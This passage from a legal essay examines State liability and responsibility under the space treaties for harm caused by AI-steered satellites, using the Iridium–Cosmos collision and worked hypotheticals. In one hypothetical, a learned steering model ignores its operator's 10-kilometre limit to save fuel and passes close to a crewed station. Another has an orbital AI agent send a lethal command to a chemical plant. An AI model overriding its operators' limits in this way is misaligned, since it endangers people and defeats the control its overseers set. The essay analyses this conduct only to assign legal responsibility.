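Compensation for the lost business is less certain. According to McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties*, it is unclear whether the Convention covers indirect losses, but the Convention's aim of restoring victims to their earlier position supports including them. State D might therefore claim $5.5 million and settle for less.

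State D never has to examine the program. Its claim would be the same whether the software had followed a fixed rule, a learned model had picked a path that no engineer would have chosen, or a person had approved the path an hour earlier. State A would owe the money even if it could show that the program had passed every test.

Under Li's proposal, the test results could change the outcome. State D would have to investigate how State A had approved the program. If the certification was sound, State D would then have to prove that the program's operation had breached a standard of care. If State D could not prove this, the warehouse owner would have to bear the loss or turn to an insurer.

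An accident may happen without anyone being at fault. Suppose regulators correctly certify that the program will drop debris outside the planned area only once in 10,000 descents. A fleet of 10,000 satellites, each replaced after five years, would make 2,000 descents a year and miss the planned area about once every five years. Most misses would hit nothing. When one did hit something, every engineer and regulator might have done their job properly. Under a fault rule the victim would then receive nothing, so certification would make accidents less likely but also move the cost of the remaining ones from the State to bystanders.

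Li could answer that absolute liability gives States no legal credit for careful certification, since they pay after an accident either way. But a State that certifies carefully should have fewer accidents to pay for. Although absolute liability can also seem harsh on State B, which only hosted the launch, State B can agree with State A in advance on how to share the compensation. It could also refuse the launch, a choice the warehouse owner did not have.

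Certification would create a conflict of interest, because in Li's account the launching State approves the system and so would help decide whether it is itself absolutely liable. The rule would also treat identical accidents differently. Someone whose property was hit by a tank from an old satellite with no AI would be entitled to full compensation, but might not be if the tank came from a certified autonomous satellite. Companies and governments would then have a reason to automate re-entry even where a person could control it just as well.

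The launching State is therefore the better party to carry this risk. It chose to permit the launch or take part in it, and it can spread the cost among taxpayers or, where its own law allows, recover the money from the operator. Launching States could still agree that whichever of them certified a faulty system should pay a larger share, but the victim would not have to wait for them to settle who owes what.

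### When nothing falls from the sky

An AI system could also harm people on the ground while its satellite stays in its proper orbit. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) describes satellites that already use AI to process images in orbit, and networks intended to provide computing in space for uses such as financial trading and the coordination of autonomous vehicles. An orbital data centre goes further, with satellites that carry the computers used to run or train AI models. Suppose an AI agent in such a centre sends a command to a chemical plant, a valve opens, and the gas kills several workers. Is this "damage caused by a space object"?

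On a narrow reading, harm from the agent's command is not damage caused by a space object, since the drafters mainly had physical impact in mind and, as Pedrazzi notes, the causal link must be fairly direct. The command would travel by radio to a ground station, pass through several networks and take effect through the plant's own equipment. If that were direct enough, a launching State might owe unlimited compensation for harmful messages that strangers sent through its communications satellites. The reasons for absolute liability also fit this case poorly, because falling debris is a danger peculiar to spaceflight, while an agent could send the same command from a server on Earth.

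The broad reading starts from the Convention's definition of damage, which does not limit how a space object may cause it. If software is a component of a satellite, as Chatzipanagiotis maintains, one can argue that the satellite caused any damage its software caused. He makes the point about spacecraft operations and does not extend it to remote commands, so this argument would go further than his. Supporters could also cite Cosmos 954, where Canada obtained money even though the debris hit nobody and wrecked no buildings. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study of satellites that would beam solar power to Earth, linked possible harm from microwave beams to liability under the Convention.

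However, radioactive debris and microwave beams are physically harmful when they reach the ground, while a command carries only information, and the harm depends on how a machine on Earth responds. This difference makes the broad reading harder to accept but doesn't rule it out, especially if the designers built the agent to control that machine.

Liability also depends on the type of loss. The workers' deaths clearly count as damage, so the dispute would be about causation. If the agent erased a company's records, State D would also have to show that the data were property. A leak of personal information would be even harder to fit into the definition, unless it injured someone's health. National Law Review lists the unlawful processing of personal data among the harms that orbital AI might cause, and says the space treaties were built for physical harms. For a pure data loss, the narrow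 reading is more convincing.

If the agent instead took control of another country's satellite and brought it down on a town, Article II would plainly apply, but the launching States of the fallen satellite would owe the town full compensation, even though they were victims of the takeover themselves. They would then have to pursue the company that ran the agent, or the State behind it, in a separate dispute.

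The broad reading would also make a victim's rights depend on where the agent was running. An operator could move the agent from a satellite to a server on the ground between commands. The families of the chemical workers would have a claim without proof of fault only if the fatal command had come from orbit, and they might have no way to find out whether it had.

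## Harm in orbit: can anyone be at fault for a machine's decision?

State A's satellite destroyed State C's weather satellite in orbit, so State C must prove fault under Article III of the Liability Convention. The Convention does not define fault, and here software chose the manoeuvre without anyone's approval. Lawyers had complained about the fault requirement long before AI made it harder to meet. Smith (2012) noted in *Collisions in Space* that the few collisions up to then had led to calls to revise the liability rules, mostly because of the need to prove fault.

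### The case that fault fails

Long argued in *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty* (2018) that Article III may not apply to the decisions of machine-learning models. His argument does not cover software that follows fixed rules.

Article III makes a launching State liable for the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible". In law, a person is an entity with legal rights and duties. Companies and trusts qualify, and a court can sometimes give judgment against a ship or a piece of land. In all these cases, Long writes, the rights and duties come from human actions. A machine that decides without human oversight has no legal rights or duties, and it decides without conscience, emotion or discretion. Long concludes that such a decision cannot be the fault of a person.

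Long also doubts that the decision could count as the State's own. Liability is usually based on something a human did or failed to do. Here, nobody could have prevented the damage except by leaving the AI out of the satellite. He does not think installing the AI can be enough for liability, because States would then use AI only to advise human decision makers, and the technology would develop more slowly.

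Even a careless State might escape liability if nobody could have foreseen what the learned system would do. Chatzipanagiotis rejects Long's argument about persons but shares this worry about causation.

State C may also be unable to find out what went wrong. Long expects that people generally won't be able to tell how the machine reached a given decision. Li adds that several AI systems may share the work, for example one that analyses the data and another that carries out the response. Different companies may have built them, for a mission with public and private partners in several countries. Suppose State A's company bought its steering model from a developer that had trained it on another firm's data. State C knows only that the satellite turned the wrong way, and each firm can say it did its own job properly.

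If these arguments succeed, State A owes nothing under Article III because it left the decision to a machine, but it might have owed the full value of the weather satellite if a controller had made the same mistake. States would then have a reason to replace human controllers with machines. To avoid leaving victims without a remedy, Long would have them rely instead on the State's duties under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

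### Whose fault counts

Article III covers damage due to a launching State's own fault as well as the fault of persons for whom it is responsible (text in Byers and Boley, 2023, *Mega-constellations and International Law*). Long's abstract mentions both possibilities, but the quotation of the article in his main argument omits the words "its fault". A State could itself be at fault if, for example, its space agency flew a satellite with software that the agency knew to be defective, and nobody would have to decide whether the software was a person.

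Restoring the missing words still leaves open the case in which a company owns the satellite and the government did nothing wrong. Chatzipanagiotis argues that in this case the "person" in Article III is the company that operates the satellite. Fault concerns what people did when they launched and operated it, so the software's legal status makes no difference. He adds that if a country gave AI systems legal personality, the State might have to answer for the AI's own behaviour, because Article III covers legal entities of every kind.

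This is the better reading. If a lorry's brakes fail, the haulage firm may be at fault for skipping an inspection. Article III requires only that the damage be due to the fault, which may have occurred months before the machine's decision, when an engineer cut short a test or a manager chose a threshold. This answers the objection Long could raise, that brakes do not decide anything.

Long is right that installing a learned model should not count as fault by itself, because the model might prevent more collisions than human controllers would. But a company can install a good model carelessly, and a rule against careless installation would not limit AI to giving advice. Long's argument also has limited reach today. He sees machines that follow human-written rules as acting on human instructions, and Starlink's avoidance software follows such rules.

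### Measuring conduct against a standard

Dennerley (2018), in *State liability for space object collisions*, points out that the Convention also sets no standard of care, and calls the Convention the only fault-based liability regime in international law. He proposes borrowing the meaning of fault from general international law. Chatzipanagiotis similarly starts from the ordinary legal meaning of fault, a negligent or intentional failure to meet a standard of conduct. He concludes that a launching State is at fault if it did not act reasonably and appropriately in the circumstances to prevent the damage. The claimant then needs a standard to compare the State's conduct with.

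Chatzipanagiotis treats the duty of due regard in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty as a standard of care, and writes that States must prove they "undertook everything possible" to prevent the harm. Read literally, this standard is too strict, because an operator can almost always take one more precaution. He also relies on due diligence, which requires a State to make its best efforts to reduce risk but not to guarantee the result. The effort required depends on how dangerous the activity is and increases as technology improves, and it can include paying for upgrades and staff. A company that was careful enough at launch may therefore fall short of the standard ten years later if it has never updated its software.

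The UN's space committee adopted seven guidelines on debris in 2007, including one on limiting the probability of accidental collisions. In 2019 it added 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. These are more specific, calling on operators to check for conjunctions during all phases of controlled flight and to share information about their objects. Byers and Boley expect such guidelines to help show whether an operator took reasonable measures. Gabriele Redigonda, in the collection by Bratu and colleagues, hopes they will gradually become a customary, and therefore binding, standard of care.

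A tribunal can use these guidelines as evidence of what careful operators do without treating every departure from them as fault. The operator could still show that it had achieved the same safety by another method. This is a reply to a State that might object that it accepted the guidelines because they were not binding, and that a tribunal should not enforce them indirectly. The vagueness of the guidelines is a bigger problem. They do not give a collision probability at which an operator must act, and no internationally accepted rule determines which satellite must give way. Chatzipanagiotis notes that without uniform rules of conduct, it may be quite difficult to train a machine to show due regard for other operators.

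**Industry practice.** Operators' usual practice can supply the missing numbers, such as the common collision-risk threshold of 1 in 10,000. Chatzipanagiotis would rely on industry practice only where it is reasonable, since competition may push companies towards cheaper and less safe methods. Byers and Boley ask whether an unusually high failure rate could also establish negligence. That idea suits learned models because an investigator could compare how often two fleets made bad manoeuvres without understanding how either model worked.

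**Training data and testing.** Chatzipanagiotis writes that the areas where a company might be at fault for an AI system include the quality and quantity of its training data, testing with other components, updates to fix flaws, clear warnings about its limits, and the possibility of human intervention. He cites an observation that a single source of orbital data is not good enough for automating critical safety decisions. He also points to the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, whose automated flight-control system gave pilots too little time to react, according to American congressional investigators. A satellite operator could make a similar mistake by relying on an analyst to take over in the last few minutes before a conjunction.

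This list largely answers the argument from opacity. State C may never learn why the model chose a particular manoeuvre, but it can ask what data the company used to train the model. If the data contained thousands of encounters with dead satellites and none with satellites that can manoeuvre, an expert could call the preparation inadequate without explaining the model's decision.

Chatzipanagiotis suggests that, at a minimum, there is fault if an AI system causes damage that a reasonable person operating a conventional spacecraft would most likely have avoided. This minimum protects victims from being worse off because an operator replaced its human controllers with software.

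Comparing software with a human team can set too low a standard, because software can do things that people can't. Suppose a new warning arrives forty minutes before a close approach. A human team that needs several hours to plan a manoeuvre could not have responded in time. The software could have planned one in two minutes, but the company had switched off late manoeuvres to save fuel. The comparison with a human team would clear the company, even though it was probably wrong to disable a manoeuvre that its own system could have made safely. For some tasks, such as coordinating thousands of satellites at once, there is no human performance to use as a standard. Chatzipanagiotis therefore adds that the operator should have taken all reasonable measures against foreseeable damage.

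His minimum can also be too strict. A system might prevent a hundred collisions that people would have missed and cause one that a person would have avoided. He would find fault in that one case even if the company had trained and tested the system properly, which is hard to reconcile with his view that fault concerns the conduct of people. It would be more consistent to treat a mistake that no competent person would have made as strong evidence of poor testing, and to let the company rebut it.

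### How much must the operator foresee?

The argument that an AI agent's behaviour was unforeseeable depends on how precisely the harm must be foreseen. An engineer can predict that a poorly tested steering system will sometimes steer badly, and that a satellite in a crowded orbit may then hit another, even though nobody can predict which manoeuvre a learned model will choose at a given moment. Courts in common-law countries generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. If a Claims Commission took the same approach, an unexpected decision by the model would rarely break the chain of causation between careless testing and a collision.

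State C must also show that proper care would have prevented the damage, which can be harder than showing carelessness. This requirement does not depend on whether the software was a person or whether anyone foresaw its choice.

In some collisions, the claimant can't identify the other object. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) reports that surveillance networks track fewer than 37,000 objects, although there are more than 1.1 million pieces of debris at least a centimetre across. This is less of a problem when two working satellites collide, since both operators will usually know whose satellites they were. It could be a serious problem for the owner of a third satellite hit a year later by a small fragment from that collision.

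### The Iridium–Cosmos collision

The best-known dispute about fault in orbit, which did not involve AI, arose from the collision of two satellites about 785 kilometres above northern Siberia on 10 February 2009. Iridium 33 was a working communications satellite owned by the American company Iridium. Cosmos 2251 was a Russian military communications satellite that had stopped working in about 1995. This was the first known collision between two satellites, according to CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009). By June 2012, American trackers had catalogued 2,201 fragments from it.

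SOCRATES, a public forecasting service, predicted a close approach between the two satellites in all fourteen of its reports in the week before the collision. But the predicted distance varied between 117 metres and 1.8 kilometres, and the last report put it at 584 metres, which ranked 152nd on the list of close approaches. Iridium's fleet alone had more than 1,000 predicted approaches within five kilometres each week. According to CelesTrak, nobody could have picked out the dangerous one from the public data.

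Iridium had also moved its satellite that morning. Shepperd, an Iridium engineer, explains in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251* that the satellite fired its thruster twice, about eight hours before the collision, to keep its place in the fleet. This routine manoeuvre raised its orbit by 8.3 metres and put it on a collision course. In 2009, before this explanation, some commentators speculated that Iridium had dodged another object and moved its satellite into the path of Cosmos 2251. Weeden, in *Billiards in space*, dismissed this as having no factual basis.

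The US military had accurate tracking data on Cosmos 2251 but did not release them to companies at the time. It also didn't know about the manoeuvre, because commercial operators had no channel for reporting one. Iridium knew about the manoeuvre but had no accurate data on Cosmos 2251. In 2011, the two organizations combined their archived data to see what they could have known. Iridium's later analysis of the replay gave these estimates:

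| Date of the simulated warning | Collision probability from US military data alone | Collision probability with Iridium's own orbit data added |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Practically zero | 1 in 4,000 |
| 8 February | Practically zero | About 1 in 800 |
| 9 February, when Iridium planned the manoeuvre | Practically zero | About 1 in 30 |
| 10 February, 76 minutes before the collision | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 13 |

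The last military estimate is higher because the analysts in 2011 knew about the manoeuvre and discarded older measurements. The estimates in the right-hand column include a cautious allowance for errors in Iridium's predictions. Without that allowance, the combined data would have crossed the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 only on 9 February, which was still early enough to change the plan. Shepperd writes that Iridium would have rejected the manoeuvre with these data and could have moved the satellite again even on the final afternoon.

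#### Was Russia at fault?

Russia's dead satellite, Cosmos 2251, collided with a working one, but the case that Russia was at fault is weaker than it seems, as von der Dunk (2010) shows in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind*. Fault requires a choice between at least two courses of conduct, and Russia had been unable to steer the satellite for more than thirteen years.

An earlier fault, such as leaving the satellite in a busy orbit at the end of its life, may be hard to establish. Von der Dunk found no duty or standard requiring an operator to bring a satellite down or move it out of the way, either in 1993, when Russia launched this one, or in 1995, when it apparently failed. The debris guidelines came in 2007. He also notes that nobody had established whether the failure was sudden. If it was, Russia may have had no opportunity to move the satellite.

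The space lawyer Ram Jakhu took a stricter view. According to Fletcher Forum's *Whose Mess is it, Anyway?*, he relied on the Corfu Channel case to argue that a State's lack of knowledge does not free it from responsibility. In that 1949 case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. But the court inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, so the judgment gives limited support for holding a State responsible when it really was ignorant. Jakhu also acknowledged that there had been little persistent objection to leaving dead satellites in space, which makes it harder to argue that Russia had broken an accepted standard.

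#### Were Iridium or the United States at fault?

Iridium could have moved its satellite if it had received a warning. If fault depended only on who had a choice, Iridium would be at fault for hitting a piece of junk. Von der Dunk calls this result counterintuitive and asks what each side knew. Russia denied knowing that a collision was likely, and the United States had what most people considered the best surveillance network in the world. A sharper criticism in The Space Review was that the American military had committed a "sin of omission", because it had enough data to warn Iridium but checked only a limited list of satellites and had apparently stopped warning the company.

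Shepperd's replay undermines much of that accusation. With the military's data alone, the risk looked practically zero until the last day. The more serious failure was that the two organizations had no way to exchange manoeuvre plans and accurate tracking data. This was probably not fault by the standards of 2009, since no rule required such an exchange. Fault would be much easier to find on the same facts today. Iridium now sends its planned paths to the military for screening, and an operator that skipped this check before a routine manoeuvre would struggle to explain why.

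#### What became of a claim

The launch of Iridium 33 would also have complicated any claim. A Russian rocket had carried the American satellite from the Baikonur spaceport in Kazakhstan, so Russia and Kazakhstan were both launching States. The United States had not registered the satellite and could deny being a launching State at all. Von der Dunk thought the operator's nationality was probably not enough to make the United States one, a narrower view than most lawyers take. He concluded that the Convention did not apply to the collision because Russia had helped launch both satellites, and the Convention is designed for claims by outsiders to a launch.

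Neither government seems to have wanted a dispute. Russia had lost a satellite that no longer worked, and Iridium had a spare. Neither side had made a claim when von der Dunk wrote, and the one-year period for claims ended on 10 February 2010. The Cosmos 954 claim is still the only one recorded, so no Claims Commission has had to decide what fault means for a collision between satellites.

### Half a collision a year

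Suppose State A's company owns 1,000 satellites, and its staff have set the software to ignore every conjunction with a collision probability below 1 in 10,000. In a typical year, the fleet has 10,000 conjunctions, each with a collision probability of 1 in 20,000. These are all below the threshold, so the satellites don't manoeuvre to avoid any of them.

The company should expect 0.5 collisions a year (10,000 × 0.00005). If the estimates are accurate and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision is about 39% in one year and 92% over five. In the third year, one of the satellites destroys State C's weather satellite.

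The company can say that it followed the usual threshold, which would be a good defence for the owner of a single satellite. With ten such conjunctions a year, that owner would expect one collision every 2,000 years. A fleet with a thousand times as many conjunctions would expect a thousand times as many collisions under the same rule, because a threshold for each encounter does not limit the total risk.

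The company could also have had the software act on all 10,000 conjunctions. If this had reduced the probability of collision in each to 3 in a million, the expected number of collisions would have fallen to 0.03 a year, or one in about 33 years. Each satellite would have made an average of ten manoeuvres a year. SpaceX already acts at much lower probabilities with a much larger fleet, so the company could hardly call the precaution impracticable.

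This company was therefore probably unreasonable to follow the threshold. Its staff could have calculated the expected number of collisions before the first launch. They did not need to know which satellite would crash, because the threshold made a crash likely sooner or later. Causation is also simple, since the software would have moved the satellite if the staff had set the threshold below 5 in 100,000.

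The company's best reply would be that its estimates of the collision risk were too high. If uncertain tracking data made the conjunctions look ten times as dangerous as they were, the company should have expected only one collision across the fleet in twenty years. It could add that 10,000 manoeuvres would have used fuel and surprised other operators. A Claims Commission might accept these arguments if the company had studied the issues when it set the threshold, but would find them less persuasive if the company had thought of them only after the accident.

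Suppose instead that an updated message puts the collision probability for one conjunction at 1 in 500. The software sends a request for human approval to move, but nobody reads it over the weekend. This is an easy case for State C, provided that there was still time for a manoeuvre when the request arrived. The question of whether a machine can be at fault does not arise, because the company's staff ignored a warning.

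Suppose instead that the company replaced its fixed rule with a learned model and uploaded it without testing. The model misreads a harmless approach and steers the satellite into State C's. The company was plainly careless, but State C must show that testing would have prevented the collision. If the model makes this mistake in 1 of every 100 encounters, a test of 1,000 simulated encounters would almost certainly have exposed it. If it makes the mistake in 1 of every 100,000, the same test would have had only about a 1% chance of finding it. State A could then argue that the collision would probably have happened even if the company had tested the model. To respond, State C would need access to the model or an expert's estimate of how often it fails.

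Finally, suppose that both satellites steer themselves and, reacting to the same warning, turn into each other. Examiners might find no error in either program, because each would have avoided a satellite that stayed on course. But NASA cautions operators about this danger, so both should have known of it. Fault would then depend on whether they had shared their planned paths and agreed who would move. If State A's company had published its plan and State C's agency had ignored it, State C would have a weak claim. If neither had tried to coordinate, both would probably be at fault.

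Article III has no rule for dividing the loss in that last case. For the damage the two satellites did to each other, a Claims Commission could sensibly borrow Article IV's rule for sharing compensation owed to third States (Irish Treaty Series, 1972).

### Repairing the fault rule

#### Standards graded by autonomy

Li would reform Article III by adding standards of care, some designed for AI systems. He proposes classifying these systems by how far human operators can control or override their decisions. Systems with little human control would have to meet stricter safety and operating standards. After an accident, investigators would ask whether the system's design, programming or operation had departed from those standards, and how well it had handled conditions its designers did not anticipate.

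Clear standards would help operators and claimants, but autonomy is a poor measure of danger. A satellite that can move itself a few metres without approval may threaten nobody. Requiring an analyst to approve every manoeuvre may add little protection if the analyst always agrees. A company could move its system into a class with less demanding standards by giving someone ten seconds to object. The standards should depend on how much harm the system could do and whether human intervention would work in practice.

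Li's standards may not need a new treaty. Chatzipanagiotis recommends non-binding international standards that specify how safe a system must be and let the operator choose how to achieve it. A claimant could then use these standards to help show fault under the existing Article III.

#### A reversed burden of proof

Under a reversed burden, State A would have to show that its company had taken reasonable care. State A is better placed to do this because it licensed the company and can order it to hand over its records, which State C usually can't do. If the system's decision could not be explained, State A would then bear the loss, since its company chose to fly a system it could not explain.

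The Convention doesn't specify how strong the proof must be. Völkerrechtsblog reports that international courts have been reluctant to settle the general question, but individual judges have favoured a lower standard for less serious disputes. One judge described this lower standard as a balance of probabilities, meaning the claim must be more likely true than not. This would make State C's task easier, but State C would still need some evidence.

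Reversing the burden of proof also has drawbacks. When two satellites collide, each State may be both claimant and defendant, so the rule would have to make each account for its own satellite. A State might also be unable to prove how carefully a now-bankrupt company tested a satellite fifteen years earlier. It would then have to pay without any evidence that anyone was careless, which comes close to absolute liability. Since Article III makes a State liable "only if" there was fault, a full reversal would probably require amending it.

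International law already has a milder solution. In the Corfu Channel case, the court refused to shift the burden of proof to Albania merely because it controlled the waters where the mines lay. But it let Britain rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence, because Albania's exclusive control made direct proof hard to obtain. A Claims Commission could treat an operator's exclusive control of its software the same way. If State A refused without good reason to produce the records, the Commission could infer that they would have helped State C.

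#### Mandatory decision logs

Such an inference works best if operators have to keep records. For each manoeuvre, a log could contain the warnings received, the estimated collision probability, the threshold, the software version, the options the software evaluated, and any human approval or objection. The satellite should send the log to the ground before it moves, since a collision may destroy the copy on board.

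In the Iridium replay, two years after the accident, analysts could reconstruct what each side had known because both had kept their data. With a learned model, the operator should also preserve the model itself, so that experts can rerun it on the same data and on slightly different encounters. The results can show whether the model often makes the same mistake, which is what State C needed to know about the untested update, though they may not explain why it chose the fatal manoeuvre.

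Companies will want to protect trade secrets, and governments may not want to reveal how well they can track satellites. The US military withheld its accurate catalogue before 2009 partly because of security concerns. Neutral experts could examine the records in confidence, but according to Völkerrechtsblog, no institution exists to appoint them for disputes about debris, and an inquiry into software would face the same problem. But any country can require logs as a condition of its licences without waiting for other countries to agree. That makes logs the most practical of these reforms, and the other two would work better with them.

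Some collisions will happen even when everyone takes proper care. Chatzipanagiotis would not extend absolute liability to these cases. He expects insurance to cover much of the loss, especially policies that owners take out on their own satellites. State C's weather agency could buy such a policy before launch, and could then replace its satellite without having to prove anyone's fault.

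## What States owe when they authorize and supervise autonomous systems

If State C cannot prove fault under the Liability Convention, it may still rely on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, as Long recommends. Under Article VI, a near miss can be enough for a claim, and the remedies are wider. State A might have to apologize, acknowledge the injury or promise that it will not happen again, and Long argues that State A could also owe compensation for economic losses that the Convention does not cover.

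In a note to the UN Secretary-General dated 3 December 2021, China reported that its crewed space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. According to the note, the second satellite was manoeuvring continuously and China did not know its manoeuvre plan. China reminded the other parties to the Outer Space Treaty that States bear responsibility under Article VI for their national activities in space. The United States replied that neither approach had met its criteria for an emergency warning. The satellites had hit nothing, so China had no claim for a collision under the Liability Convention.

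### Two readings of Article VI

The dispute over Article VI is largely about the word "national". Its first sentence makes States responsible for "national activities", including those of non-governmental entities. The second sentence, on authorization and supervision, refers only to "activities". In Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), the law professor Jack Wright Nelson considers whether the drafters deliberately left "national" out of the second sentence. They may have been careless, since the treaty's wording is inconsistent elsewhere.

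On the traditional reading, "national activities" include whatever a State's nationals do in space. The State then answers for its company's satellite as it would for one of its own, and if the company's conduct is contrary to the treaty, the State is in breach. Bin Cheng, the lawyer whose work did most to establish this reading, argued that Article VI would otherwise only repeat the ordinary rules of attribution. His supporters also cite national laws that apply abroad, such as New Zealand's, which requires permits for certain payloads that its nationals launch from other countries. But the duty to authorize private activities would explain such laws on either reading, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

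Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, challenged the traditional reading in a 2010 book. He takes "national activities" to mean "activities of the nation", so a State is responsible for a private mission only if general international law attributes it to the State. The words "non-governmental entities" would still be needed to cover a contractor flying a mission under the government's direction. Schmeichel also compares the treaty's Article II, which prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space, understood by many lawyers as appropriation by States, and Article IX, which distinguishes between activities that a State plans and those that its nationals plan.

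Steven Bartz argues in the *Journal of Air Law and Commerce* that States are responsible for their own missions but owe only authorization and supervision for private ones. He bases this distinction on the word "national" appearing only in the opening sentence.

Nelson points out that this would open a loophole, because the duty to assure conformity with the treaty covers only national activities. Purely private missions might not have to conform to the treaty. Commercial providers now account for about 70% of launches, so the treaty would govern a shrinking share of spaceflight if it did not apply to their customers' activities.

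The drafting history supports the traditional reading. Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons, then NASA lawyers, wrote in 1967 that Article VI came almost word for word from the Soviet draft. The American draft had no comparable provision. The United States asked only to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities", and once the Soviet delegate agreed, debate on the article's first two sentences ended.

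Two Soviet lawyers, Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov, later explained that the purpose was to let other States deal with a company's State instead of with "private businessmen". Each State could decide for itself whether to let private companies into space, they wrote, but it was responsible for all its activities there, including those of its companies.

The drafting history shows more clearly what the Soviet Union wanted than what the United States thought it was accepting. International law also treats such records as a supplementary guide to a treaty, after its text, context and purpose. Still, the Soviet explanation fits a sentence that expressly mentions non-governmental entities, and it avoids the loophole. The traditional reading is therefore more convincing, though Schmeichel's is arguable.

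Nelson thinks the choice of reading makes little difference to who is responsible for a breach. Even on the narrower reading, a State cannot lawfully authorize a company to do something the treaty forbids the State to do. The State must also supervise the company, so it should notice violations, and if it misses one, it can be accused of failing to supervise. In some cases, authorizing and supervising the company could themselves make its conduct attributable to the State. He gives the example of an arms manufacturer that tests weapons on the Moon, which Article IV prohibits. The manufacturer's State may well be responsible whether it approved the test or failed to detect it.

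Nelson sees a larger difference in who makes new law. He draws on M. J. Durkee, who argues that if private missions count as national ones, companies can help create customary law on their State's behalf. When a company publicly asserts a legal rule and acts on it, its State implicitly accepts the rule by staying silent. If SpaceX claimed that international law lets automated satellites manoeuvre without notice, silence from the United States could support that rule. The manoeuvres alone would be weaker evidence, because an automated manoeuvre is not a claim about the law.

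### When software breaks its operator's limits

A weapons test on the Moon takes months of planning, so a regulator has many chances to discover it. Software that departs from its instructions gives much less warning, because nobody authorized the departure and it may be over before anyone notices. The two readings can lead to different results in such a case.

Suppose State A's company instructs its steering software to stay at least 10 kilometres from State C's crewed space station. The software's learned model finds a fuel-saving path that passes 2 kilometres from the station. The crew takes shelter and loses a day of experiments, but nobody is hurt. State C complains that State A failed to show due regard for State C's interests, as Article IX requires.

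State C must show that someone's conduct fell short of due regard, and that State A is responsible for that conduct. The two readings differ only on the second point.

| Who was careless? | Traditional reading | Narrower reading |
|---|---|---|
| State A's space agency, if it operated the satellite itself | State A is responsible | State A is responsible |
| The company, while the regulator ignored warnings | State A is responsible for both failures | State A is responsible for the regulator's failure |
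| The company, although the regulator did its job properly | State A is responsible for the company's carelessness | State A is probably not responsible |
| Nobody | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |

Nelson's argument is least convincing in the third row. The company might have told the regulator that its model had passed every test, but left out a simulation in which the model ignored the 10-kilometre limit. A diligent regulator could miss this. State A would still answer for the company's conduct on the traditional reading, but on the narrower one State C would have to identify a fault in State A's supervision.

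The company's instruction is a weak defence on either reading. If engineers had no good reason to believe that the software would respect the limit, they were careless to rely on it. On the traditional reading, however, due regard concerns how people conduct their activities, so State A may have no breach to answer for if the company tested the system thoroughly and could not reasonably have prevented the close pass.

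Under Article 7 of the general rules on State responsibility, the conduct of a State organ, or of a person or body with governmental authority, counts as the State's own when they act in that capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. This rule does not cover software that breaks its limits, because software is not a State organ or a person or body with governmental authority.

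### Attribution when a machine acts for the State

The general rules of attribution matter most when a State flies the spacecraft itself, through its armed forces or space agency. They would also decide many private cases if Schmeichel were right. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin examines how these rules work when a machine takes part in the decision.

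Some lawyers think the answer is obvious, since a State is responsible for everything its armed forces do in their official capacity, with or without AI. Boutin thinks they skip a step. A State can act only through people, so there must be some human act or omission to attribute to it. If a soldier formally supervises a system but has no real influence over what it does, the harm may not result from the soldier's conduct at all. She therefore looks for the people whose choices did contribute to it:

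- If an operator has genuine control, as when software only helps a soldier recognize what the soldier can also see, the operator's own conduct is the basis for attribution.
- If a system runs by itself once activated, as some air defences do, the relevant conduct is the decision to activate it and the choice of limits. An override button changes little if the operator has almost no time to use it.
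- If a system recommends targets and a person approves them, the answer depends on whether that person can really assess the recommendations. People tend to follow a machine's advice when they cannot check it, and responsibility may then rest on the decision to adopt the system.
- If future systems became so independent that their behaviour had only a weak link to any human choice, the law could treat the system itself as an agent acting under the State's direction or control. The rule on disobeyed instructions might then apply to it.

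Boutin advises against the last solution because it would suggest that machines can have moral agency or legal personality. The solution also seems unnecessary. She writes elsewhere in the article that people can always trace wrongful conduct involving AI to human choices. Even if a satellite is highly independent, somebody chose to launch it, decided what it could do on its own, and either provided a way to stop it or didn't.

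Boutin's analysis applies easily to a military satellite that avoids collisions autonomously. If the duty officer has thirty seconds to veto a manoeuvre and sees only a green light, blaming the officer makes little sense. The commanders who bought the system and approved its limits had time to ask how often it failed. She concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for States, because the relevant human conduct has moved from the operator to the people who decided to use the system.

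This conflicts with Long's view that a State should not be responsible merely because it deployed an intelligent spacecraft. The disagreement is smaller in practice because Boutin's clearest example is a decision to deploy a system without verifying its reliability, which goes well beyond deployment alone.

A State can also commit a breach before it uses a system. Boutin argues that States must build their international obligations into military AI from the beginning and test the systems they buy. A supplier's refusal to disclose the design does not excuse the State. If engineers find that a system cannot comply with the law, the State must stop the project or give people enough of a role to make it comply. She bases these duties on humanitarian and human rights law, so they do not automatically apply to a civilian regulator that licenses a company's satellite. For space activities, Article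 VI provides a separate basis, since it requires States to assure conformity with the treaty.

Wedenig (2025), in *State Responsibility for AI-enabled Space Activities*, argues that lawyers should turn from the space treaties to general international law. He finds the treaties inadequate for advanced AI and considers the general rules better suited to its complexities. He emphasizes one of those rules, the old principle that one must not use one's own property in a way that injures another's. He also questions the International Law Commission's decision to separate State responsibility from liability for harm caused by lawful activities.

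Unlike the space treaties, general international law has developed rules on whose conduct counts as the State's and when an omission is wrongful. It also requires a State to end a continuing breach, which matters if a faulty program is still steering a thousand satellites.

For private spacecraft, though, replacing the treaties would leave State C worse off. Under the ordinary attribution test, State A would not be responsible for a company it had merely licensed, so State C would lose the broad rule that the traditional reading finds in Article VI. It could also lose the benefit of absolute liability for harm on the ground. Article III of the Outer Space Treaty already requires States to follow international law in their space activities, so a tribunal can use the general rules to fill gaps while still applying the treaties' special rules.

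### Does a State give up control under Article VIII?

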